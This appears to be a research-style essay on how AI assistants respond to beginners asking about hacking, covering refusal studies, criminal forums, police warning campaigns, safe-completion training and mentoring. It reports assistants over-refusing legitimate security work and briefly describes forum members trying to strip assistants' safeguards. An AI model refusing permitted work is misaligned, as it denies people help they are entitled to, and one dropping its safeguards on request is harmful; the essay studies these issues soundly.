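If assistants still behaved like this, they would teach beginners the wrong lesson, because they would be more likely to refuse a pupil who mentioned asking the school for permission than one who had not asked. This is an inference from a contest whose students knew far more about security than most beginners do.

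Newer models may treat claims of authorisation differently. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target? (2026)* reports no lasting refusals in 400 runs with four models when the work was described as authorised testing. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. A model that believes every such claim is too permissive, because it helps anyone willing to lie.

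Assistants also still refuse legitimate requests. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), which argues for specialised security models, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused legitimate security tasks in two or three of every five runs. Someone who was refused could therefore have received an answer by asking again, which makes it hard for a beginner to learn anything about the assistant's rules from its behaviour. In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5.1 blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. None of these newer measurements used questions from beginners.

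### The complaints, and the case for caution

Security researchers complained repeatedly about Anthropic's safeguards in 2026. In April, PiunikaWeb reported that Claude Code had begun to block exploit work it had helped with days earlier. Earlier material in a conversation could make it reject even a simple follow-up, which forced people to start again. One researcher called this "absolutely obnoxious". After Fable 5 came out in June, the French site Developpez reported in *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité* that even simple requests, such as analysing code, were setting off the filters. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

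Complaints like these show that the problem is real but not how common it is, because people whose work goes smoothly have no reason to post about it. The large fall in blocks later in the year suggests that the critics were at least partly right. Tim Becker, one of the researchers in the April report, went further and argued that real attackers run models on their own machines, so the blocks mostly affect defenders. That may be true of the most sophisticated attackers, but Anthropic has banned hundreds of accounts for malicious activity, so it isn't true of all of them.

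Anthropic bases its case for caution on what its strongest models can do, and describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting weaknesses than all but the most skilled people. It argues that such a model could give criminals help they could not get from sources such as search engines. It also argues that a harmful request may be worded exactly like a useful one. Classifiers sometimes miss dangerous requests, so a wide safety margin makes it more likely that an error falls on the safe side. The company also presents the margin as a condition of releasing the model to the public at all. Without it, people who want help with essays or spreadsheets might have had to wait for it.

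This argument is reasonable for rare and powerful capabilities, but beginners seldom ask for those. An encyclopaedia contains everything needed to answer Request A, and an older model can answer it well. Anthropic's practice of passing blocked requests to Opus 4.8 fits this view, because it withholds the newest model's abilities while still providing ordinary explanations, which beginners would lose if the assistant simply stopped at the block.

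The remedies also suit professionals better than beginners. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lets people whose security work is blocked apply for looser safeguards, but applicants must verify their identity and describe their work, and a curious 15-year-old has no such work. A beginner may also take a mistaken block as a sign that the question was wrong, whereas a professional is likely to recognise the mistake.

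## What people do after a refusal

When an assistant refuses a beginner's question, the beginner can drop the subject, ask again or look elsewhere. Critics of refusals worry about the people who look elsewhere, because some of them might end up among criminals. A refusal turns a curious person into an offender only if that person keeps looking, finds a worse source than the assistant, gets drawn into the community around it, and commits a crime they would not otherwise have committed. Resentment may drive all this, but someone who isn't annoyed may also keep looking because they still want the answer.

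People can drop out at every step. Imagine that an assistant refuses 1,000 curious beginners and 500 keep looking. If 50 of them reach a criminal source, ten join its community and two commit a crime because of it, the 1,000 refusals have produced two new offenders. If 250 reached a criminal source and the later proportions stayed the same, the refusals would produce ten new offenders. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real values for most of them.

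### How much people mind

Psychological reactance is the resistance people show when they feel that someone is threatening their freedom to choose. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) explains that it can strengthen the wish to do what someone has advised against. A teenager who hears that hacking is not a suitable subject may become more eager to learn about it, partly to show that the choice is theirs.

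Cox and colleagues asked 158 people to imagine making choices such as ordering a burger or watering the garden with a hose, and had a chatbot correct them. People felt more reactance and were less inclined to follow the advice when the chatbot bluntly told them what they should and should not do than when it made polite suggestions. Participants also found the polite chatbot rather dull. The researchers cite an earlier study of people refusing requests from friends, in which softer wording seemed polite but did not necessarily stop the friend from asking again. Politeness may therefore reduce resentment without making people less likely to repeat a request.

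Unlike advice, which people can ignore, a refusal withholds something they want. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested refusals directly with 480 American adults, who each rated eight chatbot replies. Participants received an innocent or a malicious motive for each question, such as wanting classic jokes for a coffee-table book or wanting to rework the jokes to offend people. The replies ranged from a full answer to "I can't answer that."

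Every kind of refusal scored worse than a full answer. Flat refusals did worst, especially on helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again. Partial answers lowered scores less than half as much as flat refusals did on all the positive measures. Refusals that gave a reason or offered related information instead fell in between. Yet the nine AI models that Zheng and colleagues examined seldom gave partial answers, and the systems that developers use to score replies during training often ranked partial answers lowest.

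The partial answers in this study were deliberately vague and included no notice that anything had been left out, so some participants may have liked them because they did not notice the omission. Participants were also role-playing, and they rated how they felt about a single reply rather than deciding what to do next. Their assigned motive made little difference overall, but those given a malicious motive reacted worse to refusals than those given an innocent one. If real users react similarly, curious learners mind refusals less than malicious users do.

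Giving a reason seems to help only when refusals are rare. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 American adults an AI's replies to 18 questions. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the replies were refusals. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and the averages for the refusals were:

| Refusals among the 18 replies | Without a reason | With a reason |
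|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The improvement in the bottom row was small enough to be due to chance. The AI in this experiment refused because it lacked good information, not because the question was dangerous, so applying the result to security questions is an inference. If the result does apply, explanations would least help a beginner who asks about hacking every day, because that person would probably be refused most often.

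Nahar and colleagues also found that people were more satisfied with invented answers than with refusals, although they could tell that the invented answers were less accurate than true ones. A beginner might also prefer a confident but mistaken tutorial to a refusal. However, people who received two refusals with reasons were only slightly less satisfied overall, with an average of 3.21 across all 18 replies, compared with 3.38 for people who received none.

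### Whether they leave or ask again

Ratings show how people feel about a refusal, but not what they do afterwards. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured behaviour in two large collections of real conversations with 15 AI models. The study compared pairs of users who sent almost identical requests to the same model, where the model refused one user and answered the other. Which user was refused was largely down to chance, so the comparison is a little like an experiment.

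For about half of the models that Kireyev could measure precisely, users were 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to carry on after a refusal than after an answer. The other models showed no clear effect. With one of them, users seemed slightly more likely to carry on after a refusal, which Kireyev traced to persistent users retrying the same request.

This is the best evidence so far on what people do after a refusal, but it doesn't show what they do after they leave, which matters most here. They may have lost interest, opened another assistant or gone to a hacking forum, and the logs look the same in each case. The logs also cover conversations on every subject, and people asking about hacking may be more determined than people asking for jokes.

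No published study appears to have followed people for weeks or months after a refusal to see where they turned next or whether they committed a crime. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked about lasting effects in *Beyond the Single Turn*, but in conversations about mental health. They surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, who rated examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from harmful to helpful. The average was 3.49 for the short term and 4.07 for the long term, so on average people expected a refusal to do slight harm at first and make little difference later. These were mostly opinions about other people's experiences, since only 13 of the users had been refused when seeking support themselves.

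### Where else they can ask

For most of what a beginner wants to know, the obvious next step after a refusal is a search engine, a video or another assistant, none of which requires contact with criminals. Someone who wants help that all the main assistants refuse can download a model that other people have altered so that it no longer refuses requests. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) describes a search for such models on three underground forums. The researchers collected 16,106 listings, of which only 32 were relevant, and these named 61 models in total. The advertised uses included erotic role-play and writing malicious code.

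More people may use these models than the listings suggest. The researchers found the listings by searching for the models' names, so the 16,106 are not a sample of everything criminals trade. People also have little reason to advertise on a forum something that anyone can download elsewhere for free. The most permissive source of answers for a refused beginner therefore need not involve a criminal community. A teenager could run an altered model alone at home. Its answers might be more dangerous than a forum's, but nobody would be there to offer admiration, stolen accounts or a first criminal job.

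Criminals also sell their own AI services. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) looked for signs of how well these work in more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 discussions that mentioned AI between November 2022 and December 2025, read about 3,200 closely, and later added a smaller sample that ran to July 2026.

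The services attracted plenty of excitement but few satisfied customers. Forum members asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking and complained that the tools could not produce working code without an expert's guidance. Hughes and colleagues saw no significant evidence that beginners had succeeded in using them to learn or to build something that worked. People who said they had developed one well-known service admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". The ready-made scripts already circulating on forums were more useful to people with little skill.

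Forum members also tried to make mainstream assistants drop their safeguards. This became harder after late 2024, when most methods stopped working within a week. Members could still use older methods on downloaded models, but they found these models slower and much less capable. In 2026 many members took up ordinary coding assistants, mostly for routine programming, and newcomers complained that they could not get anything useful out of them. Fraud also increased, as sellers offered cheap access to popular assistants when they had no access to sell. A refused beginner who goes to one of these forums for an AI tool may be more likely to be cheated than to learn anything.

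The forum evidence may be incomplete, because people who have found a profitable method have good reason to keep quiet and the researchers could not see private groups. It also seems to conflict with the tests in which an AI agent completed attack exercises almost unaided, perhaps partly because most forum members were not using agents for hacking. If so, criminal use could grow quickly once they learn to use agents this way, even if the models do not improve.

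### Whether they join in and offend

Hughes and colleagues found that newcomers to forums valued the company and the sense of being a hacker as much as the knowledge. Many members disliked it when others posted text written by AI. One wrote, "I come here for human interaction," though the researchers altered the wording to protect the member's identity.

This weakens the claim that refusals send people into criminal communities. A beginner who mainly wants to belong may seek out a forum even if an assistant answers every question, and one who mainly wants an answer has little reason to stay on the forum after getting it. But people do not always know in advance which they want. The men interviewed for *Pathways to Criminal Hacking*, for example, went looking for information and found recognition too.

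The forums have changed since most of those men joined. Members complain that traffic is falling and that the membership is ageing and less active. On the forums that deal in fraud, discussions are now more likely to be about advertising and making money than about how computers work. A curious teenager might find these forums boring, or learn about scams instead of hacking.

Some forum members blame the decline on the AI summaries that Google displays above its search results. If they are right, some people already stay away from forums because they get answers elsewhere, as critics of refusals would expect. But the members are only guessing, and the people who stay away may be those who would have read one post and left.

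There is even less evidence about whether refusals lead people to offend. Finding an offender whom an assistant had once refused would not show that the refusal contributed, because people who intend to commit a crime are more likely to be refused. Researchers would need to compare similar people who asked the same question and received different replies. Kireyev's method does this, but only for what happens inside the conversation. An accusing refusal could conceivably have some of the labelling effect that criminologists worry about with police warnings, but nobody has tested this.

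### When police closed the booters

Researchers have measured displacement more directly after police operations against booters. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) examines two waves of closures by police in several countries, including the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. The first wave closed about half of all booters operating at the time. Most of the booters closed in the second wave had already come back once.

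| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters closed | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | Fell by 20–40%, for about six weeks at most | No clear change |

Attacks often fall around Christmas anyway, so the closures may have caused only part of the drop after the first wave. Vu and colleagues checked four separate sets of attack records, including booters' self-reported totals, and all four showed attacks falling and then recovering.

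Most of the booters that returned used nearly the same name as before, but together they attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than the closed sites had. Messages in their chat channels also fell, from about 1,000 a week to 300 over two months. Many customers seem not to have followed the booters to their new addresses, even though the operators announced them publicly.

Vu and colleagues could also see who tried to reach the closed sites, because police had redirected the traffic to a page the researchers ran. About 653,000 internet addresses appeared in the records, 75% of them for only one of the closed booters. The records omit anyone who went straight to a booter that was still running, and one person may use several addresses, so the 75% can't be read as the share of customers who gave up. The records suggest that most customers were not very careful, since only about 2% of visits came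 through a known proxy or similar service for hiding a visitor's location.

Attacks could recover without most of the visitors because new booters opened. The two largest booters survived both waves and did not grow much at the others' expense, so the recovery came mainly from small newcomers. A few heavy users may also account for a large share of attacks. If 90 customers buy one attack a month each and ten customers buy 50 each, losing all 90 casual customers cuts attacks by only 15%. Vu and colleagues found that one closed booter received a surge of around 500 requests a day for a month and a half, mostly from a single account. They think the account probably belonged to somebody who resold attacks and had not noticed that the booter was gone.

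In 2016, the largest hacking forum of the time closed the section where people advertised booters. Its customers scattered across chat channels that each promoted a single service, and no central meeting place replaced the old one.

Unlike most beginners who ask an assistant about hacking, booter customers have already decided to attack somebody. When their usual booter closes, the replacement is another criminal service, whereas a curious person who is refused can often find what they want in a textbook. Police also closed many booters at once and put up a notice explaining that the attacks were illegal. When one assistant refuses, people can still ask another, and the first may not have mentioned the law. People can therefore probably get round a refusal more easily than a booter closure, but those who do are less likely to end up dealing with criminals.

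### Who goes elsewhere and who stops

The displacement argument is that refusals achieve little because determined people find what they want elsewhere. The usual reply is that many would-be offenders are not determined, so a small obstacle is enough to stop them. Hughes and colleagues take this view of AI safeguards, which they think add enough trouble and expense to keep misuse from growing even if people can get round them. Vu and colleagues similarly argue that turning denial-of-service attacks from something anyone can buy into something only a few skilled people can do would be a success for police. Collier and Thomas worked on both studies, so the two are not fully independent.

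Displacement, or turning to another source, is likely among people with a lasting motive and some knowledge of where to look, such as the reseller or a fraudster who needs a new tool every month. A refusal delays them, but stops them only if no other source is as good.

A small obstacle such as a refusal can be enough to stop someone acting on impulse. A 15-year-old who has just lost a game and asks for a program to knock a friend's console offline may calm down before finding another way to do it, unless another friend first mentions a booter, a service that knocks people offline for a fee.

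However, a refusal that puts off a teenager who half wants to cause trouble will probably also put off one who is half interested in learning about security. People who defend refusals because casual offenders give up easily should therefore expect some casual learners to give up too. But if refusals are pointless because attackers will always find another source, there is also less reason to worry about learners, who have more sources to choose from.

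The claim that refusals push people towards crime is most plausible for beginners who are persistent but have no criminal plans, know of no good legal place to learn, and are lonely enough to value a forum's welcome. Some of the offenders criminologists have interviewed were like this as teenagers, but most curious people probably are not.

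## Warnings, redirection and partial answers

A reply that declines a request can still warn that an act is a crime, suggest a lawful way to pursue the same interest, or answer the harmless part of the question. Nobody appears to have tested such replies on beginners who ask an assistant about hacking. The closest evidence comes from police warnings to people searching the web for denial-of-service attacks, and from a chatbot on a pornography site. Applying this evidence to assistants is an inference.

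### Search advertisements against booters

From late December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that appeared when young people in Britain searched for terms such as "booter". The adverts stated that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Anyone who clicked reached a page about the harm to victims, the consequences for offenders and lawful uses for the same skills. In January 2018 Google displayed the adverts about 12,700 times, and they drew 517 clicks.

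*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared attacks on British and American targets, using records from decoy servers that attackers had unknowingly included in their attacks. During 2017, attacks on targets in both countries grew, with a slope of 3.2 for Britain and 5.3 for the United States. While the adverts ran, the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British slope fell to −0.1. Attacks on British targets stayed level until August, then spiked and began to grow again.

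The adverts may not fully explain that result. Days before they started, a British court sentenced a 19-year-old over a booter called vDOS, and attacks on British targets were about 20% lower for the next three weeks. The agency was also visiting suspects at home and running workshops. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023) suggest in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* that the visits, alone or together with the adverts, may have caused the change.

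Moneva and Leukfeldt evaluated seven later campaigns that the Dutch police ran or coordinated in six countries in 2021 and 2022. They compared the change in attacks in each country with the change in three or four similar countries that had no adverts. For example, if attacks rose by 10% in Denmark and by 30% in its comparison countries, they would credit the adverts with a reduction.

| Campaign | Estimated change in attacks | p-value |
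|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, early 2021 | +5.8% | 0.654 |
| Netherlands, autumn 2021 | +29.6% | 0.029 |
| Denmark, winter 2021–22 | −26.9% | 0.110 |
| Finland, winter 2021–22 | +14.1% | 0.571 |
| Norway, winter 2021–22 | −7.4% | 0.737 |
| Portugal, winter 2021–22 | −36.1% | 0.023 |
| Sweden, winter 2021–22 | +3.1% | 0.843 |

Only two of the seven results pass the usual test of significance (a p-value below 0.05), and they point in opposite directions. Seven independent tests would produce at least one such result about 30% of the time even if the adverts did nothing. The fall in Portugal is also uncertain, because a week-by-week analysis showed mostly increases there. Moneva and Leukfeldt attribute those increases to unusually few attacks in the baseline week.

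However, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The adverts reached people in a particular country, but the decoy servers recorded which country the attackers had targeted. In leaked records from one booter, only 48% of attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands. If the adverts had persuaded one in five Dutch attackers to stop, attacks on Dutch targets might have fallen by only about 10%, too little to distinguish from normal variation. Moneva and Leukfeldt concluded that police should not justify the adverts solely by a fall in attacks, though informing people about the law could be a reason to run them. The National Crime Agency has since bought more adverts as part of an international operation against booters.

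The first Dutch campaign also tested what its adverts should say by rotating four versions for about three months (Moneva, Leukfeldt and Klijnsoon, 2022, *Alerting Consciences to Reduce Cybercrime*). A "DDoS" attack is a denial-of-service attack that comes from many machines at once.

| Approach | Headline | Share of displays clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Social | DDoS ruins it for everyone | 9.3% |
| Deterrent | A DDoS attack is illegal | 7.6% |
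| Informative | Do you want to DDoS a game? | 7.0% |
| Reorienting | Play fair; losers do DDoS | 5.4% |

A click shows that an advert caught someone's attention, but not that it changed their mind. Someone who reads "A DDoS attack is illegal" has already received the message and has little reason to click. About 85% of those who did click left the next page immediately, and the rest stayed for about 17 seconds on average. Some were probably not potential attackers. Searches jumped on the day of a large attack in the Netherlands, and many of those searching may just have wanted to know what had happened.

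### Warnings on decoy computers and school networks

Other researchers have put warning banners on decoy computers, which they set up to attract intruders and record what they do. A banner might warn that the system is monitored or that unauthorised access is a crime. Moneva and colleagues reviewed these experiments and found that the banners did not make a first intrusion less likely. Only one experiment found that they discouraged intruders from returning, and the effect was very small. In one experiment and its replication, intruders left sooner after seeing a banner, but later researchers have disputed this finding. Many of the "intruders" may also have been automated programs, which a threat of prosecution would not deter.

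Warnings worked better in an experiment by Prichard and colleagues, where some halved visits to a site offering "barely legal" pornography. People browsing such a site may be easier to deter than someone who has already broken into a computer. If so, this result is more relevant to curious beginners, who usually haven't broken into anything yet.

In British schools, pupils who looked up computer crime used to see the same "access blocked" page as pupils who tried to watch Netflix. The National Crime Agency replaced it with a warning and a link to its Cyber Choices programme's website. ITPro's *NCA plots education drive to crack down on children exploring cyber crime* reports that the agency saw a "significant reduction" in searches for booters during a four-week trial in a few schools and planned to extend the page to more than 2,000 schools.

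An "access blocked" page is much like an assistant's bare refusal, so a careful version of this trial would be very informative. But the agency did not tell ITPro how pupils reacted to the Cyber Choices site or whether it influenced them. The article also omits the size of the fall and any figures from schools that kept the old page. Pupils who see a police warning on the school network can simply search on their phones instead.

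### A chatbot that redirects people

The closest precedent for an assistant that redirects people concerns a much more serious crime. In February 2021, the pornography site Pornhub began warning users in the United Kingdom whose searches suggested they were looking for child sexual abuse material. In March 2022, it added reThink, a chatbot that told them such material was illegal and offered to connect them with Stop It Now, an anonymous helpline for people worried about their own behaviour.

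Few people accepted the offer. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) reports that the chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times. Users asked it for more information 1,656 times, or about once per 1,700 displays, and clicked through to the helpline's website 490 times. The helpline identified 46 people who had probably contacted it because of the chatbot or the warning. Some people saw the chatbot repeatedly, so the share of people who responded was higher than the rate per display, but nobody knows by how much.

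Searches for abuse material did become less common. Scanlan and colleagues compared three Julys, including one in which the site had temporarily switched off the chatbot:

| Month | What users saw | Share of searches that triggered a warning |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Warning only | 0.101% |
| July 2022 | Warning and chatbot | 0.080% |
| July 2023 | Warning only | 0.088% |

The share fell by about a fifth after the chatbot arrived and rose by about a tenth when it disappeared. This pattern is better evidence than a single fall, although the site had also changed the wording of the warning shortly before the last of the three months. Scanlan and colleagues had no data from before the first warning, so they could not measure the effect of the warning itself. They also acknowledge that people who stopped searching on Pornhub may have looked elsewhere.

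The chatbot gave scripted replies, and about 80% of users pressed buttons rather than typing. In the sample the researchers examined, about half of the typed conversations went badly, because the script had no suitable answer to what people wrote. Modern assistants would handle many of those conversations better.

Redirection might work considerably better for hacking than it did for the reThink chatbot, but this is a guess. No lawful version of child abuse material exists, so the chatbot could only try to stop people and offer help. Someone curious about breaking into computers can do almost the same thing legally on a practice machine, so an alternative is easier to offer. Shame and fear of exposure probably also discourage people from contacting a helpline about sexual interest in children, whereas a teenager may be proud of an interest in hacking.

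### What seems to matter

The adverts, the school page and the chatbot all appeared while a person was looking for something. This timing makes sense in theory, because a warning can remove an excuse just before someone needs it, but none of these studies compared it with showing the same message a week earlier. Moneva and Leukfeldt point out that a search may come months or only seconds before an attack. An assistant has an advantage because it can see what the person is asking for. It could answer "how does this attack work?" without a warning, and warn only when asked to carry out an attack.

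It is less clear how much the sender matters. Half of the Dutch adverts led to a police page and half to an e-sports company's page, and visitors behaved almost identically on both. But most of them left too quickly to notice whose page it was, so the result is weak evidence on whether people trust the police more than a games company. An assistant doesn't have police authority and would have to earn trust by getting the law right. Assistants should also not copy some other police tactics. Vu and colleagues describe police-run services meant to weaken trust in the booter market and make customers feel at risk. An assistant that pretended to help and then frightened people would damage trust in its honest advice too.

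Warnings can mention legal consequences, harm to other people, or both. The British adverts warned about the law, and they coincided with the most encouraging result. Legal warnings can correct a false belief among some booter customers, since sellers claim that their services are legal. Richard Clayton, who worked on the study of the British adverts, told Krebs on Security (2020) that many would-be customers are "all too eager to believe" this claim. In the Dutch test, however, an appeal to friends and other players drew more clicks than a legal warning. Nobody has compared how the two kinds of message affect what people do afterwards.

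The alternative also has to suit the person and be available. The least popular Dutch advert suggested training for e-sports competitions, which probably doesn't appeal to someone looking for a way to knock a rival offline. Use of the reThink chatbot peaked at 10 p.m., an hour after the helpline's latest closing time, and the helpline was closed at weekends. An assistant can offer to start on something lawful straight away, including at night and at weekends.

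### Safe completions

Police warnings don't answer the question, but an assistant can give a warning along with the safe part of the answer. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has trained its models to give such partial answers since GPT-5, and calls the method "safe-completion" training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company previously trained models to decide whether to comply or refuse. It now trains them to choose among three replies: a direct answer when there is no material risk, a general answer without operational detail when the subject is restricted, and a refusal with a reason and an alternative when even a general answer would be unsafe.

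The model then practises, and a scoring system rewards its replies. Each reply receives a score from 0 to 1 for safety and another for helpfulness, and the reward is the two multiplied together. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a relevant alternative or a well-explained refusal. Here is how the scoring might work for request C, from the pupil who wants to check the school's website for weaknesses, with invented scores:

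| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions for breaking in | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Common weaknesses, advice on permission and a practice site | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

Because the safety and usefulness scores are multiplied, a reply that does badly on either one gets a low score overall. Training therefore favors the third reply, which scores highest.

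Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, on subjects including computer crime, hate speech and private information. GPT-5 gave safe replies to dual-use prompts 9 percentage points more often than o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had trained to refuse. Its replies were also more helpful. But GPT-5 was a more capable model, so the training method may explain only part of the difference.

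The researchers therefore also compared two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. The one trained on safe completions was again safer on dual-use prompts, and slightly more helpful. Its helpfulness improved most on malicious prompts, where it offered warnings and alternatives instead of just refusing. It was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about crime, although Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably not severe.

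People who reviewed replies to 2,000 prompts about crime reached similar conclusions. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They judged the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, and the rest were ties.

OpenAI was testing its own method, and the automated grading somewhat favoured it. Hard refusals scored lowest on the helpfulness scale, while safety advice and alternatives, which the training encourages, scored higher. The human reviewers did not use that scale, so their preference is more persuasive. Yuan and colleagues published no separate result for computer security, and nobody checked what users did after reading the replies.

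OpenAI has kept this approach in its published rules, the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) tells models to follow the instructions of users and developers except in specific categories that require "refusal or safe completion". Other researchers want to improve refusals without turning them into partial answers. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that aims to add explanations and constructive alternatives to refusals without changing which requests the model refuses. That would suit request B, for a program to knock a friend's console offline, because an assistant should refuse it, however politely.

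### Judging the answer instead of the asker

A model trained to judge the asker looks for signs of bad intent, so small changes in wording can affect its answer too much. Yuan and colleagues describe two requests for the same technical details about setting off a firework material from a distance. The first sounded like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered it in full. The second began "Tell me how to light", and o3 refused. When given the first version, GPT-5 withheld the specific figures and suggested that the user consult safety standards and a licensed professional.

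OpenAI's models now have to consider whether a reply would make a harmful act materially easier, whoever reads it. This removes much of the incentive to lie. An attacker who invents a school project gets the same general explanation as a real pupil, and it contains little that would help with an attack. The drawback is that honest users gain nothing by telling the truth, so a pupil with written permission from the school may get the same limited answer as one with a grudge.

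OpenAI does consider intent in some cases. Under its policy, the model should politely refuse a user who clearly states a wish to cause harm, even if the information is general enough to give to anyone else. The 15-year-old who sends request B would not get an explanation of denial-of-service attacks, but could get one by sending request A, a simple question about how they work. This apparent inconsistency does little damage because the explanation does not include a working program, and refusing request B avoids the impression that the assistant is willing to join in.

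Judging each answer separately has the same weakness as Linder and colleagues' scales: someone could ask ten narrow questions about a single website and assemble the answers into a plan.

### Three replies to each request

Here is how an assistant might answer request B, the program to knock a friend's console offline:

- Refusal: "I can't help with that."
- Warning: "I can't help with that. Knocking someone offline is a crime in Britain, even if it's a friend and you mean it as a joke."
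- Partial answer with redirection: "I won't write that one. It's a crime in Britain even as a joke, and it could take everyone else in your friend's house offline too. If someone has been doing this to you, I can help you protect your connection and report them. Or if you want to write something that works over a network, we could make a small game for the two of you to play."

And request C, how to check the school's website for weaknesses:

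- Refusal: "I can't help with testing that website."
- Warning: "Testing a website without permission can be a crime in Britain, even if you only want to help."
- Partial answer with redirection: "Has whoever runs the site agreed to this? You'd need their permission first, because testing it without that can be a crime even if you mean well. School sites often have old software, weak passwords or private pages that anyone can open. I can show you how to look for those on a practice site now, and help you write to the school."

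The longer reply to request B answers very little of the request, because almost any technical detail would help the attack. The remark about the rest of the household is modelled on the Dutch advert that drew the most clicks. The sentences about the law resemble the British adverts, whose effect later campaigns did not clearly reproduce. Following a lesson from the reThink helpline's opening hours, both longer replies offer something the assistant can start on at once, but nobody has tested whether a teenager would accept.

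The evidence best supports giving general information and withholding the detail. OpenAI's reviewers preferred such replies, and in an earlier experiment people minded partial answers much less than flat refusals. Both results are about how people judge a reply, so they don't show that the pupil will wait for permission. No study here tested opening with a question about permission, as the reply to request C does. The question might make the pupil stop and think, or it might just teach them to answer "yes".

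### When a warning sounds like an accusation

The headline of Techdirt's *Criminalizing Teens' Google Searches Is Just How The UK's Anti-Cybercrime Programs Roll* (2021) is a version of a common objection to legal warnings. The British adverts warned gamers aged 14 to 20 that the agency would take action if they bought an attack. Searching for a booter is not a crime, and some of the teenagers who searched for one may have been victims trying to find out what had happened to them.

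The reThink chatbot provoked strong reactions. One user typed "i did nothing wrong", and another said they had searched for the term by accident. Some people called the helpline in a panic because they thought they were on a watch list or would go to prison. Scanlan and colleagues saw only a small sample of conversations, and being accused of seeking child abuse material is far worse than being accused of hacking. Even so, a nervous 13-year-old who asks about school websites could easily read a paragraph about the Computer Misuse Act as a threat.

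Leaving out the law would be unfair to the same 13-year-old, who may not know that well-meant testing can be a crime. The warning can be about the act instead of the person. "Testing it without permission can be a crime" makes clear what to avoid, whereas "what you are trying to do is illegal" implies that the pupil meant to do it. Polite wording also tends to provoke less reactance, but a pointed message can attract attention. The text under the most popular Dutch headline included an accusatory question about whether readers really wanted to spoil their friends' games for a prank, though some people may have clicked because it annoyed them.

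Warnings can also become tiresome. In the survey of young people whom British police had contacted, most said they already knew that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. reThink lost much of its effect after about three months, possibly because the same users kept seeing the same message. Someone who asks about security every day does not need a reminder of the law each time. An assistant could explain the need for permission once, when a request first involves somebody else's system, and leave it out when the person is only asking how an attack works or practising on a machine built for that purpose.

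## Mentoring: teaching skill together with lawful habits

An AI assistant can tell a pupil to ask the school for permission, but a mentor can also ask a week later what the school said. Mentoring gives learners feedback on their own work, a role to grow into, and introductions to other people who hack lawfully. In Hack_Right placements, for example, young offenders learn from professionals inside a company. Members of criminal forums also learn from each other, have their skill rated and find company, so a lawful alternative may need to offer the same.

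*Mentoring Interventions to Affect Juvenile Delinquency and Associated Problems* (Tolan, Henry and colleagues, 2013) defines mentoring as extended contact between two people, one of whom has more experience, knowledge or power and can serve as an example to the other. The definition excludes professional relationships such as teaching and therapy. An AI assistant has plenty of knowledge but is not a person, so applying mentoring research to it is an inference.

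### Does mentoring reduce offending?

Tolan and colleagues combined 46 studies of mentoring for young people who had offended or were at risk of doing so. Twenty-seven were randomized trials, and the other 19 used matched comparison groups. The effects below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means mentored participants did better.

| Outcome | Studies | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
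|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 25 | 0.21 | 0.17 to 0.25 |
| Aggression | 7 | 0.29 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| Drug use | 6 | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.29 |
| School achievement | 25 | 0.11 | 0.03 to 0.31 |

An effect of 0.21 is modest. If half of the young people without a mentor were above a certain level of delinquency, about 42% of those with a mentor would be. Effects also varied widely between programmes, from −0.25, where mentored participants did worse, to 1.73. Some studies with disappointing results may never have been published, and correcting for this lowers the delinquency estimate to 0.18.

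Programmes had larger effects when they emphasised emotional support or advocacy (speaking up for the young person, for instance at school), and when mentors took part to advance their own careers. Programmes that emphasised teaching also seemed to do better, but this difference was not significant once Tolan and colleagues took the studies' designs into account. All these comparisons are tentative because many studies included so little detail about what mentors did.

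If they are right, assistants are best at a part of mentoring that has weaker evidence behind it. An assistant can explain a security weakness at any hour and help a pupil write to the head teacher, but it can't attend the meeting. It can also encourage a teenager, though they may value this less than encouragement from a person who has chosen to spend time with them.

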